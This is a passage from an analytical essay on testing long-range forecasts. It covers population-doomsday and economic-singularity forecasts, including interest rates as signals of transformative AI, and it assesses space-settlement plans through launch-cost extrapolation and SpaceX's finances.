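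The acceleration in the formula contributed little to its success. The formula's growth rate in 1960 was about 1.5% a year. Applying that constant rate to the actual 1960 population gives predictions of 5.4 billion people for 2000 and 7.3 billion for 2020. The first is about as accurate as the formula's prediction, and the second is far more accurate than the formula's.

The forecast also fails at the late end of its margin of error. Moving the date to 2032 still gives a population of about 15 billion in 2020, nearly twice the true number. The margin covered only the uncertainty in fitting the date to the data, not the chance that the formula was wrong.

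Von Foerster and colleagues were confident partly because earlier estimates would have converged on the same date. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4% further in time than their last observation, but over those few decades the population had to grow from 3 billion to infinity.

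The forecast failed because birth rates fell. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and a little over two by the 2020s. As people became richer, moved to cities, stayed at school longer and gained access to contraception, they chose smaller families. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that a higher standard of living would make the population grow faster, but the relationship reversed. They were right that technology would keep feeding people, so testing their forecast against food supply data would have supported it even while the rest of their argument was failing.

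The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two thousand years. The paper also calls for a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. Families did shrink to about that size, mostly because parents wanted fewer children, though China also limited births by law. The forecast can therefore be read as a warning that became unnecessary, but on that reading its close fit up to the 1990s was not evidence that a singularity was coming.

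### New dates from the same curve

Yakovenko, a physicist, re-examined the curve with data up to 2023. He plotted 1 divided by the population, which under von Foerster's rule falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. He found such a line only between about 1700 and 2000, and he attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Growth was much slower before 1700, so von Foerster and colleagues were wrong to apply one formula to two thousand years. The line reaches zero in 2030 if it is extended past 2000, but the actual figures bend away from it.

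In place of a singularity, Yakovenko predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. That peak already looks too low. The World Bank figures he uses put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023. At roughly the recent pace of about 70 million more people each year, it would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The United Nations' 2024 projections show growth continuing until the 2080s, to more than 10 billion. Yakovenko's forecast declines steeply because it uses a curve that falls as fast as it rose, and the curve doesn't account for births, deaths or people's ages.

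Researchers also disagree about when the old pattern ended. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) uses the relative growth rate and dates the change to about six decades ago, while Yakovenko uses total population and dates it to around 2000. The same difference between the two measures made the 1960 formula appear to hold in 1987.

Even a good fit can leave the date very uncertain. Johansen and Sornette tried three dates, 2030, 2040 and 2050, on data up to 2000. Yakovenko notes that all three gave exponents within 14% of 1, so the data could not clearly distinguish between them. Johansen and Sornette settled on 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and world output. They knew population growth had been slowing since 1970 but took this as a sign that the transition to a "new regime" had begun. If both acceleration and slowdown count as signs of an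 approaching singularity, growth data can't test the forecast.

### From people to output

World output is a better test than population for today's forecasts, which don't predict that AI will raise birth rates. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Growth in the model speeds up as output rises, as it did with population in von Foerster's, but random shocks also speed it up or slow it down. The model therefore gives a range of dates for output becoming infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not take infinite output literally, but he thought the result showed that steady growth was less stable than most economists assume.

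The random shocks make the model more realistic but harder to refute, since a few slow decades could be bad luck. In a simplified version without shocks, where output is proportional to 1/(2047 − *t*), the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left until 2047, or 5% in 2027, 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2042. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, so it was already behind this simplified schedule in 2026. By the late 2030s it should be easy to tell whether the schedule has failed.

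Participants in a forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, gave two reasons to expect a later singularity than Roodman's model predicts. One is that periods of fast or slow growth tend to last. Growth had been relatively stagnant for about 40 years, and a participant estimated that accounting for this would push the model's date back by at least 20 to 40 years. The other is that population growth may have driven most of the past acceleration. More people had more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed still more people. That feedback stopped when families became smaller. The long historical record can't show whether AI will restart it by doing the work of additional researchers, as Davidson proposes.

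### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, proposed tests based on how the economy is changing instead of extending one long curve. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final journal version 2021), he asks whether information technology can replace all other inputs to production. He divides inputs into labour and rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software.

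The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, the measure that the weak-link argument relies on. Making half of all tasks a thousand times as productive almost doubles output at an elasticity of 0.5, but multiplies it by 266 at an elasticity of 2. If some of the extra output then goes into more and better computers, growth keeps speeding up.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed amount of labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution between the two of 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wages are rising by 200% a year in year 80 because the economy grows faster than their share shrinks. A singularity could therefore occur without wages falling.

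He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year and applied six tests to American data. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab later kept three of the tests and added its own indicators. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* gives the results as of July 2026.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: estimates are close to 1 | Left out as hard to estimate |
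| Productivity growth speeds up | Failed | Neutral |
| A growing share of income goes to owners of capital | Passed, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Failed | Left out because the ratio might fall instead |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Passed, but more than a century away | Mild on two measures, strong on a third |
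| Productivity gains that official figures miss show up in industries outside information technology | Failed | Left out as hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". He estimated the timing by extending trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%. That share had been rising in America by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100. He warned that nobody fully understood the rise, and some economists suspect that much of it reflects housing or measurement errors.

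A singularity would consist of trends speeding up, so extending a trend at its current speed is a questionable way to date it. The tests also depend on changes that might come late. Even if companies build AI in 2035 that can do nearly all office work and research, American productivity up to 2014 probably looked the same as it would have otherwise. The failed productivity test was therefore good evidence against an acceleration already under way, but weak evidence about the 2030s. One participant in the forum discussion took a similar view. On economic arguments alone, he put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably under 50%, which is far from ruling it out.

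Believers in the singularity have also had trouble explaining slow productivity growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes Kurzweil's 2024 book, where he admits that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s and calls this one of the "great economic mysteries" of the past decade. Growth has picked up since then, but KfW Research (2026), part of Germany's state development bank, leaves open whether AI or the business cycle is the cause.

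The Stanford team rated six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. None contradicted a transformation, but the team saw "no decisive evidence". The neutral indicators included growth in output and productivity, and a measure of how close the electronics industry is to running without labour.

These ratings look more favourable to believers than they are. For each indicator, the team simulates how far it might stray by chance from its 2010 level. A value in the top 5% of the simulated range counts as strong evidence, the next 15% as mild and the bottom 20% as contradictory. If all twelve indicators had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, about 0.6 would be expected to rate as strong, 1.8 as mild and 2.4 as contradictory. In fact, 2 rated as strong, 4 as mild and none as contradictory.

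But an indicator can also earn a strong rating by continuing a rise that began long before modern AI. The team chose this rule deliberately, because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. Both strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in companies' assets, reflect such trends. These trends show that the economy has kept moving in the direction Nordhaus described, but not that it has sped up. Ordinary commercial success for software would also raise both shares.

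### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets might react much earlier than output, because investors trade on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates are the best place to look. They define transformative AI as technology that either pushes growth in world GDP above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Their argument has five steps:

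1. People value an extra dollar less when they are rich. Those who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow.
2. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either, because they won't be alive to spend the money.
3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates (rates after inflation) have to rise to attract lenders.
4. Investors in bonds are good at gathering information, and prices reflect what they collectively believe.
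5. Long-term real interest rates are low.

In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating it.

The first three steps rest on standard economics. The usual textbook rule is

real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction,

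where *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1% and *γ* is 1, steady growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives 31%. A 28% yearly risk of extinction on top of 2% growth would also give 31%.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-protected bonds to check the link between real interest rates and growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They acknowledge that these are only correlations and that the data points overlap. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. But none of these countries has had growth close to 30%, so the evidence comes from differences of a few percentage points.

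They prefer interest rates to share prices because shares could move either way. Faster growth would increase companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worthless. Interest rates should rise if investors expect either faster growth or extinction, so a rise can't show which one they expect.

The size of the predicted rise depends heavily on how *likely* investors think transformation is. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, use a model in which a bond's payment is worth nothing to its owner after either extinction or an end to scarcity. If there is a probability *p* that one of these comes before the bond pays out in *h* years, the yield has to rise by about −ln(1 − *p*)/*h*. For a single payment due in 30 years, this works out as follows:

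| Chance of "doom" or "bliss" within 30 years | Rise in the yearly yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5.4 |

Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors as a group do not think transformation is 80% likely within 30 years. They are very weak evidence against a 10% chance, because central banks and government borrowing often move rates by more than a third of a percentage point in a few months. Ten-year real rates in the United States rose by about three percentage points between 2021 and late 2023, largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

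The Stanford Digital Economy Lab included the ten-year real interest rate among its indicators. It rated the indicator as neutral in an earlier version of its page and as mild evidence by July 2026. In both versions, the lab described rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

Critics have disputed several of the steps. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing, so rates need not rise. The objection has some force, because if AI brings cures for diseases that are untreatable today at any price, people might save more to afford them.

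Others doubt that fear of extinction would stop people from saving, since someone who expects disaster may still prepare for the possibility of surviving. The formula already takes this into account. Someone who thinks survival has a 50% chance still saves, but values the savings half as much because they are useful only to survivors. A more serious objection is that ordinary savers may not think this way at all.

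In Maresca's model, by contrast, a household's share of the work done by AI depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives (*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, 2025). Households therefore compete for wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to 10 to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. If he is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

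The fourth step is probably the weakest. Investors who think the market is wrong can borrow at today's low rates or bet that bond prices will fall, but they profit only if other investors come to agree with them while money still matters. If that takes fifteen years, they may have to give up before they are proved right, and if it doesn't happen before AI arrives, they gain nothing. The market's mistakes about a singularity could therefore last longer than its mistakes about next year's inflation.

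### Bond yields around model releases

To separate the effect of AI news from other influences on interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi looked at short periods around model releases. They identified 15 releases of major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. If investors learn from each release how fast AI is progressing, bond yields should move around those dates.

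Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days after the release. Yields on inflation-protected and company bonds fell similarly. By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, the releases made investors expect slower growth, a lower chance of doom or bliss, or both. In the simplest version of the model, an average release cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points.

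Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. Yields may have fallen because investors had expected even more from the models, or because they were relieved about the risk of extinction, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the models were bad. The result is also compatible with rising AI share prices, since AI companies can make large profits without speeding up the whole economy.

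However, other news could explain some of the declines. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank's failure sent investors rushing into government bonds. Three more releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023. Over November and December, the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by about a percentage point as inflation eased and investors began to expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates.

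Andrews and Farboodi average over many dates so that unrelated news should cancel out, and they test how often such a large fall would occur by chance. That test assumes release dates are as good as random. With only 15 events, a few unlucky dates can still change the average a lot.

The total is also hard to believe. Fifteen falls of 0.12 points add up to 1.8 points, or somewhat less because some of the periods overlap. Yet ten-year yields rose from about 3.9% at the start of 2023 to about 4.6% at the end of 2024. If the releases had the full measured effect, something else must have raised yields by more than two points. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that part of the measured effect has nothing to do with AI.

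Companies' investment appears to support the opposite conclusion. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* models the spending plans of the five largest cloud companies, about $755 billion for 2026. In the model, average economic growth has to rise from 2% to 7% to justify this spending. But the model assumes that these companies know what they are doing and can build without delays, so its growth forecast reflects their optimism. It also assumes that they can borrow from the rest of the world at a rate that their own investment doesn't affect. Under that assumption, a boom in one country need not raise interest rates much, so low rates and heavy spending can both make sense.

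### Growth up to 2030

Growth figures will eventually be the most direct test, but for the next few years people with very different views of AI may expect similar growth. In a 2026 survey, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

Asking about each case separately is useful because two people can give the same growth forecast while disagreeing about how likely rapid AI progress is and how much it would raise growth. In an invented example, Anna gives rapid AI progress a 60% chance but expects weak links to limit growth to 3% if it happens. Ben gives it only a 10% chance but expects it to bring 8% growth. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. Anna's average forecast is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6%, and Ben's is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6%.

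Growth figures can also fail to show which speed of AI progress has occurred. Take another invented example, in which average growth from 2027 to 2030 should be 2% under slow progress, 2.5% under moderate progress and 3.5% under rapid progress. Recessions, wars and interest rates can easily move a four-year average by a percentage point, so suppose that actual growth varies around each figure with a standard deviation of one point. An observer who starts by thinking the three speeds equally likely would then reach these conclusions from the growth figures alone:

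| Average growth, 2027 to 2030 | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 2.5% | 35% | 40% | 24% |
| 3.5% | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| 5% | 3% | 12% | 86% |

Growth of 2.5% would barely change the observer's estimate of whether progress had been rapid. Even 3.5%, a very good result for a rich country, would leave almost an even chance that it had not. Only growth near 5%, the top of Moll and Imas's baseline, would be nearly conclusive evidence of rapid progress. A forecast of 20% or 30% growth by 2030 would be easy to refute, but few people who expect AGI by 2030 also expect growth that fast.

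Growth data are more informative when people first measure the speed of AI progress in another way, such as with tests built from paid work. If progress is slow, Anna and Ben both expect 2% growth, so the growth figures can't show which of them understood the economy better. If progress is rapid, Anna expects 3% and Ben expects 8%, and a few years of ordinary national accounts should distinguish the two forecasts.

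## Testing forecasts of large-scale space expansion

Growth and interest rates are weak evidence about forecasts of space settlement, because a million people on Mars would be only about one in 8,000 of humanity. Earlier plans for space are better evidence, and many of them had target dates that have passed. A plan can fail because it meets physical or biological limits, costs too much, attracts too few customers or takes longer than expected. The reason matters for later forecasts, because a plan that only needed more time can still succeed.

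### Apollo and the Space Shuttle

In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and NASA achieved it in July 1969. Twelve astronauts had walked on the Moon by December 1972, but nobody has landed there since. Apollo cost about $26 billion, unadjusted for inflation, and NASA's spending peaked at more than 4% of the federal budget. Once the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, Congress had little reason to keep paying so much.

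Between 1968 and 1971, more than 90,000 people joined the airline Pan Am's waiting list for flights to the Moon. There seemed to be private demand as well, but joining was free and nobody knew what a ticket would cost, so the list was evidence only that people liked the idea. Pan Am never flew anyone to the Moon, and it closed in 1991.

Apollo landed people on the Moon on schedule, so the physics was sound. Its only customer was the US government, which wanted to get there before the Soviet Union, and no business was ready to continue the flights once that goal was met.

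NASA designed the Space Shuttle to make spaceflight routine and cheap. O'Neill counted on it, and on larger rockets derived from it, to launch whatever the Moon could not supply for his colonies. In his 1974 article, he estimated that the first colony would need about 10,000 tonnes from Earth. A Shuttle could carry roughly 27.5 tonnes to low orbit, so the colony would have needed about 360 flights, not counting those for the fuel to go on to its site, which was as far away as the Moon. In the early 1970s NASA's planners had in mind up to 60 flights a year, at which rate 360 flights would have taken six years. The Shuttle actually flew 135 times in thirty years, and at that rate they would have taken 80 years.

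In 1972 NASA expected a Space Shuttle flight to cost $10.5 million, or about $56 million in 2010 dollars. The actual average was about $1.5 billion, including development. The planned figure excluded development, so it is fairer to compare it with the roughly $450 million per mission that NASA later reported, which is still eight times the plan.

The low flight rate and the high cost were closely connected. If an agency spends $3 billion a year on staff and buildings regardless of how often it flies, that comes to $50 million per flight at 60 flights a year and $600 million at five. NASA expected a low price because the Shuttle would fly often, and expected it to fly often because a low price would attract customers, so the two expectations were not independent reasons to believe in cheap spaceflight.

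Launch costs therefore stalled O'Neill's plan before anyone could test whether there was demand for his orbital power stations or whether thousands of people could live in a rotating cylinder.

### Launches and asteroid mines that never came

In the late 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration and its advisory committee on commercial space transportation expected around 50 commercial launches a year worldwide until 2010. They had good commercial evidence, since the committee asked the industry about its plans and several companies were spending billions of dollars on satellite networks for telephone calls and internet access. But from 2001 to 2010 the world averaged about 21 commercial launches a year.

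The satellites generally worked, but too few people paid to use them. Iridium, whose 66 satellites could connect a telephone call from almost anywhere, began service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy nine months later. Its handsets were bulky and expensive, and ordinary mobile networks had spread faster than its planners expected. Teledesic, which had planned to provide internet access from hundreds of satellites, stopped work in 2002. The forecasters had counted the launches these companies planned, but those launches did not happen once the companies failed.

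Teledesic's idea was about twenty years early. By the end of March 2026 SpaceX had around 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit, most of them providing internet access. Space Foundation (2026) counts a record 329 orbital launches in 2025, 165 of them by SpaceX. Anyone who concluded in 2002 that satellite internet would never be profitable would have been wrong, because Teledesic failed on cost and timing.

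The new launches are weaker evidence of demand for space travel than they seem, because SpaceX is its own largest launch customer. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3* reports only 12 launches for other customers between July and September 2026. Most of SpaceX's other launches carry Starlink satellites, which are ultimately paid for by people who want internet access on Earth.

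Asteroid mining had an even shorter history as a business. Planetary Resources announced its plans in 2012, with backing from Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt, and hoped to have a fuel depot in space by 2020. A rival, Deep Space Industries, followed in 2013. Planetary Resources put two small test satellites into orbit, but neither company sent a spacecraft to an asteroid before it was sold. Planetary Resources ran short of money, and a blockchain company bought it in 2018. A space company bought Deep Space Industries a few months later.

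It is possible to bring material back from an asteroid. NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned about 122 grams in 2023, at a cost of more than $1 billion, or nearly $10 million a gram. A mine would aim to be much cheaper than a scientific mission, but gold sells for at most a few hundred dollars a gram. Planetary Resources pointed out that a single 500-metre asteroid could contain as much platinum as people have ever mined. That much platinum would be worth an enormous sum at today's price, but selling it would drive the price down. The companies' failure is therefore evidence against the forecasts' assumptions about cost and demand, and mostly against their dates, because the companies ran out of money before they could try to mine anything.

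### Musk's dates for Mars

Musk has given several dates for reaching Mars that came much sooner than his million-person city:

| Forecast made | What Musk or SpaceX expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | A Dragon capsule without a crew on Mars as early as 2018 | SpaceX dropped the plan in 2017 |
| September 2017 | Two cargo ships on Mars in 2022, a date Musk called aspirational | Starship made its first test flight in 2023 |
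| September 2017 | The first people setting off in 2024 | Nobody went |
| December 2020 | People on Mars in about 2026 | Nobody went |
| September 2024 | Starships without crews leaving for Mars in 2026 | SpaceX put the Moon first in February 2026 |

These failures are all missed dates. SpaceX has never sent a Starship to Mars, so they don't show that the rocket could not land there, that the trip costs too much or that nobody would buy a ticket. But the delays are evidence of how hard the work is. In 2017 the first cargo landing was supposed to be five years away, and in early 2026 Musk still expected to wait five to seven years before starting on a Mars city.

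Starship has made real progress and met SpaceX's short-range forecast. In a prospectus filed before its flotation, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX said it expected the rocket to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and it did so by the end of September. Gulf News reports that the first orbital flight carried 26 of the new V3 Starlink satellites and added about ten times as much capacity as a launch on the older Falcon 9. That was less than half of a full load, as SpaceX expects up to 60 of these satellites to fit on one Starship.

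A Mars mission also requires refuelling in orbit, landing a ship as tall as a fifteen-storey building in very thin air, and keeping a crew alive for years. CP24 points out that nobody can yet take even one person to Mars. In *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing*, Roytburg (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Paul Sutter, who compares Musk's timeline to announcing a camping trip for next weekend without having bought any supplies.

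Settlement could also fail because of biological problems that better rockets would not solve. The longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon in 1972, so nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy in Mars's gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. Closed habitats have problems too. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves for two years inside Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona, and the oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. People could study closed habitats on Earth and partial gravity in a rotating space station long before anyone built a city on Mars.

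### Extrapolating the cost of launching

Musk's city depends on cheap transport, so launch prices may give an earlier sign than his dates. The usual tool for extrapolating them is Wright's law, which takes its name from the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright. In 1936 he described how the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. For launches, the rule would be

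cost = starting cost × 0.8^*d*,

where *d* is the number of times that total output has doubled.

A commonly quoted price for Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's largest rocket before Starship, is about $1,500 per kilogram. Forecasters often want to know when launching will cost $100. The cost would have to fall to a fifteenth of its present level, so

*d* = ln 15 / −ln 0.8 ≈ 12.14.

After 12.14 doublings, cumulative output would be about 4,500 times its current level. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total by the end of March 2026, so it would have to reach about 33 million tonnes. Even if each of its 165 launches in 2025 had carried Falcon 9's maximum load of 23 tonnes, the year's total would have been 3,800 tonnes. At that rate, launching 33 million tonnes would take almost 9,000 years.

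SpaceX hopes to launch far more than that. It wants to put data centres in orbit, powered by sunlight, and estimates that adding 100 gigawatts of computing power a year would take thousands of launches and about a million tonnes. At a million tonnes a year, the 33 million tonnes would take 33 years. But the answer changes enormously if the cost falls by something other than 20% per doubling:

| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings from $1,500 to $100 | Total output needed | Time at a million tonnes a year |
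|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7 | 400 billion tonnes | 400,000 years |
| 15% | 16.7 | 770 million tonnes | 770 years |
| 20% | 12.1 | 33 million tonnes | 33 years |
| 30% | 7.6 | 1.4 million tonnes | 17 months |
| 40% | 5.3 | 290,000 tonnes | Under 4 months |

Launch data don't support any one of these rates. The world had made about 1,000 orbital launches by the end of 1970 and about 4,000 by 2000, which is two doublings. At 20% per doubling, the cost should have fallen by 36%. But Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, found in 2018 that the average cost had stayed at roughly $18,500 per kilogram over those three decades.

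Falcon 9 then cut the cost by about 85%, to $2,700 per kilogram. At 20% per doubling of total launches, this should have taken more than eight doublings, but the world's total had grown by less than half since 2000. A new company had designed a cheaper rocket and built most of it in-house, without waiting for the whole industry to gain experience. SpaceX attributes the $2,700 to the first Falcon 9 of 2010, but Jones calculated it from the 2018 advertised price of $62 million and a load of 22.8 tonnes, which the first version could not lift.

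By 2024 SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for about $70 million, roughly 10% less than in 2018 after inflation. Over the same period the total number of Falcon flights rose from about 50 to about 400. That is three doublings, which should have cut the price by almost half at 20% per doubling. SpaceX's own costs may well have fallen further, because reusing boosters saves money and a company with little competition can keep the savings. But settlers would have to pay what SpaceX charges.

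Believers in cheap launches reasonably argue that Starship is a new product and should start its own curve. If it cost $1,500 per kilogram on its tenth flight, reaching $100 would take a 4,500-fold increase in cumulative flights, to 45,000. At 100 tonnes each, those flights would carry about 4.5 million tonnes, much less than 33 million. Fuel doesn't rule out $100 per kilogram either, since it should cost a million dollars or two per flight, or $10 to $20 per kilogram. SpaceX aims to cut the cost to at least 99% below the historical average, which would be $185 per kilogram or less. Better rocket designs have reduced costs sharply before, so the target is plausible, but Wright's law can't be used to predict when it might be met.

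The law can at least be used to estimate the cost of launching a settlement. Suppose a Mars city needs a million tonnes of cargo, a figure Musk has used, and that delivering each tonne takes five tonnes launched into Earth orbit, mostly fuel. Launching 5 million tonnes would increase SpaceX's total output nearly 680-fold, or by 9.4 doublings. If the cost fell 20% per doubling, it would drop from $1,500 to about $184 per kilogram by the end. The launches would cost about $1.3 trillion in total, or 72 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue, excluding anything on Mars itself. Settlement could therefore bring launch costs down by itself, but only if someone first paid for the expensive early launches.

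### A pay award with two conditions

In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion shares, divided into 15 nearly equal parts. Each part vests, or becomes his to keep, only after SpaceX has both reached the market value set for that part and established a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The first part requires a market value of $500 billion, and each later part requires $500 billion more than the one before, up to $7.5 trillion.

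Press reports often described these terms incorrectly or incompletely. Roytburg wrote that the shares vest only at the top value of $7.5 trillion, while CP24 reported that Musk would receive them in parts as the value rose, without mentioning that every part also requires the colony. Under the actual terms, Musk would receive four of the 15 parts if the colony existed and the company were worth $2 trillion, but he would receive none without the colony, even if the company were worth $7.5 trillion.

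The board included both a colony and a set of market values because either could happen without the other. By June, SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion after its first day of trading, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. That was enough for four of the market values, but nobody was living on Mars. A colony could also be built without the company reaching those values, because governments might pay for one that earned its builder very little, much as the United States paid for Apollo.

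The two conditions could still be related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SpaceX has a 20% chance of reaching a value of $7.5 trillion in the next fifty years and a 2% chance of founding the colony. Even if the colony were possible only in futures where SpaceX reached that value, reaching it would raise the colony's probability only to 2/20, or 10%. If the two were independent, the probability would stay at 2%.

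The award is also poor evidence that the board thinks a colony is likely, because it costs shareholders no money if it never vests. It has some value to Musk even without a colony, since he can vote the shares in the meantime. SpaceX granted him another 302 million shares on similar terms, which again require both a market value and a physical achievement, in this case data centres beyond Earth instead of a colony.

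As a test of a forecast, the colony condition sets a clear number but no date. Musk must still work for SpaceX when the board certifies the colony, so in practice the deadline is the end of his career there. He will turn 100 in 2071, about the earliest date that his own timescale now allows for the city. The board also decides whether the condition has been met, and Musk controls the election of its members. An outsider who wanted to bet on the colony would need a different judge and a definition of "permanent".

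### SpaceX's sales and the market it claims

SpaceX divides its business into three parts: launches and spacecraft; connectivity, which is mainly Starlink; and AI, which it added by merging with Musk's company xAI in February 2026. The figures for 2025 include xAI as if it had belonged to SpaceX all along.

| | Space | Connectivity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.1 billion (22%) | $11.4 billion (61%) | $3.2 billion (17%) |
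| Operating profit or loss in 2025 | −$0.7 billion | $4.4 billion | −$6.4 billion |
| Capital spending in 2025 | $3.8 billion | $4.2 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $1.8 billion (12%) | $5.2 billion (36%) | $7.6 billion (52%) |
| Market that SpaceX claims | $370 billion (1.3%) | $1.6 trillion (5.6%) | $26.5 trillion (93%) |

The Space column understates the importance of rockets because it counts launches for customers but not the value of launching SpaceX's own satellites. But most of the recent growth is unrelated to space. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that AI revenue had passed Starlink's. Most of the AI revenue came from renting out computing power in data centres on the ground, according to Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. One contract commits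 Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month, though either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

Governments pay for much of the rest. Condon (2026) notes in *‘We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs’* that a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 came from the US federal government. NASA has been a reliable customer for decades, but the end of Apollo showed how quickly a government's priorities can change.

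The $28.5 trillion market that SpaceX claims is roughly the size of the American economy. This figure is a total addressable market, meaning all that customers might spend on the kinds of product a company could sell, whoever they buy from, so it is not a forecast of SpaceX's sales. Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, warns that such figures are notoriously optimistic. By far the largest part is $22.7 trillion for AI software and services for businesses, where SpaceX competes with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others.

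Space makes up 1.3% of the total market SpaceX claims, and the company's breakdown gives no separate figure for settling Mars or the Moon. Its list of "future markets" includes passenger transport to Mars, energy production on the Moon and asteroid mining, but SpaceX acknowledges that these industries "do not exist today" and may never become commercially viable. The figures in the breakdown could therefore all be correct even if nobody ever lives on Mars.

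SpaceX's operating loss in 2025 came mainly from its AI business, which lost $6.4 billion. Its Space business lost only $0.7 billion, although the company spent $3 billion on Starship research and development. Lichtenberg attributed the operating loss largely to the cost of developing Starship, but the loss is a poor measure of how much SpaceX was sacrificing for Mars.

### The share price since the flotation

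SpaceX sold its shares at $135 each in June 2026. They closed at $160.95 on the first day, soon peaked at $225.64 and later fell as low as $104.83, according to finanzen.at's *If You'd Invested $10,000 in SpaceX at Its IPO* (2026). The share price is probably a poor measure of the probability of a city on Mars, because it more than halved within six months and the probability is unlikely to have fallen that much.

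The largest moves in SpaceX's share price mostly coincided with news about subjects other than space expansion. Morningstar's *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations* reports that the shares rose to $201.68 on the third day of trading, as SpaceX announced that it would buy the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion in new shares. On 4 December they fell by about 5% to $131.55, which valued the company at around $1.8 trillion. *SpaceX Aktie fällt unter den Ausgabepreis* (2026) attributes the fall to doubts about a merger with Tesla, the approaching date when early shareholders could sell, and bad news for AI companies in general.

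Even investors who care about Mars would hardly move the price, because profits from settlement are so far away. Suppose that a Mars business would be worth $10 trillion in 2075, that it has a 5% chance of existing, and that investors want a return of 8% a year. Its value in 2026 is

0.05 × $10 trillion / 1.08⁴⁹ ≈ $11.5 billion,

or 0.6% of SpaceX's market value. If investors came to think the colony twice as likely, the shares should rise by about 84 cents. They fell by more than eight times that much on 4 December alone. Complete certainty would account for $230 billion, or 13% of the company's value. The share price is therefore close to useless as a test of settlement, even if investors are perfectly well informed.

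### Whether Starlink can pay for settlement

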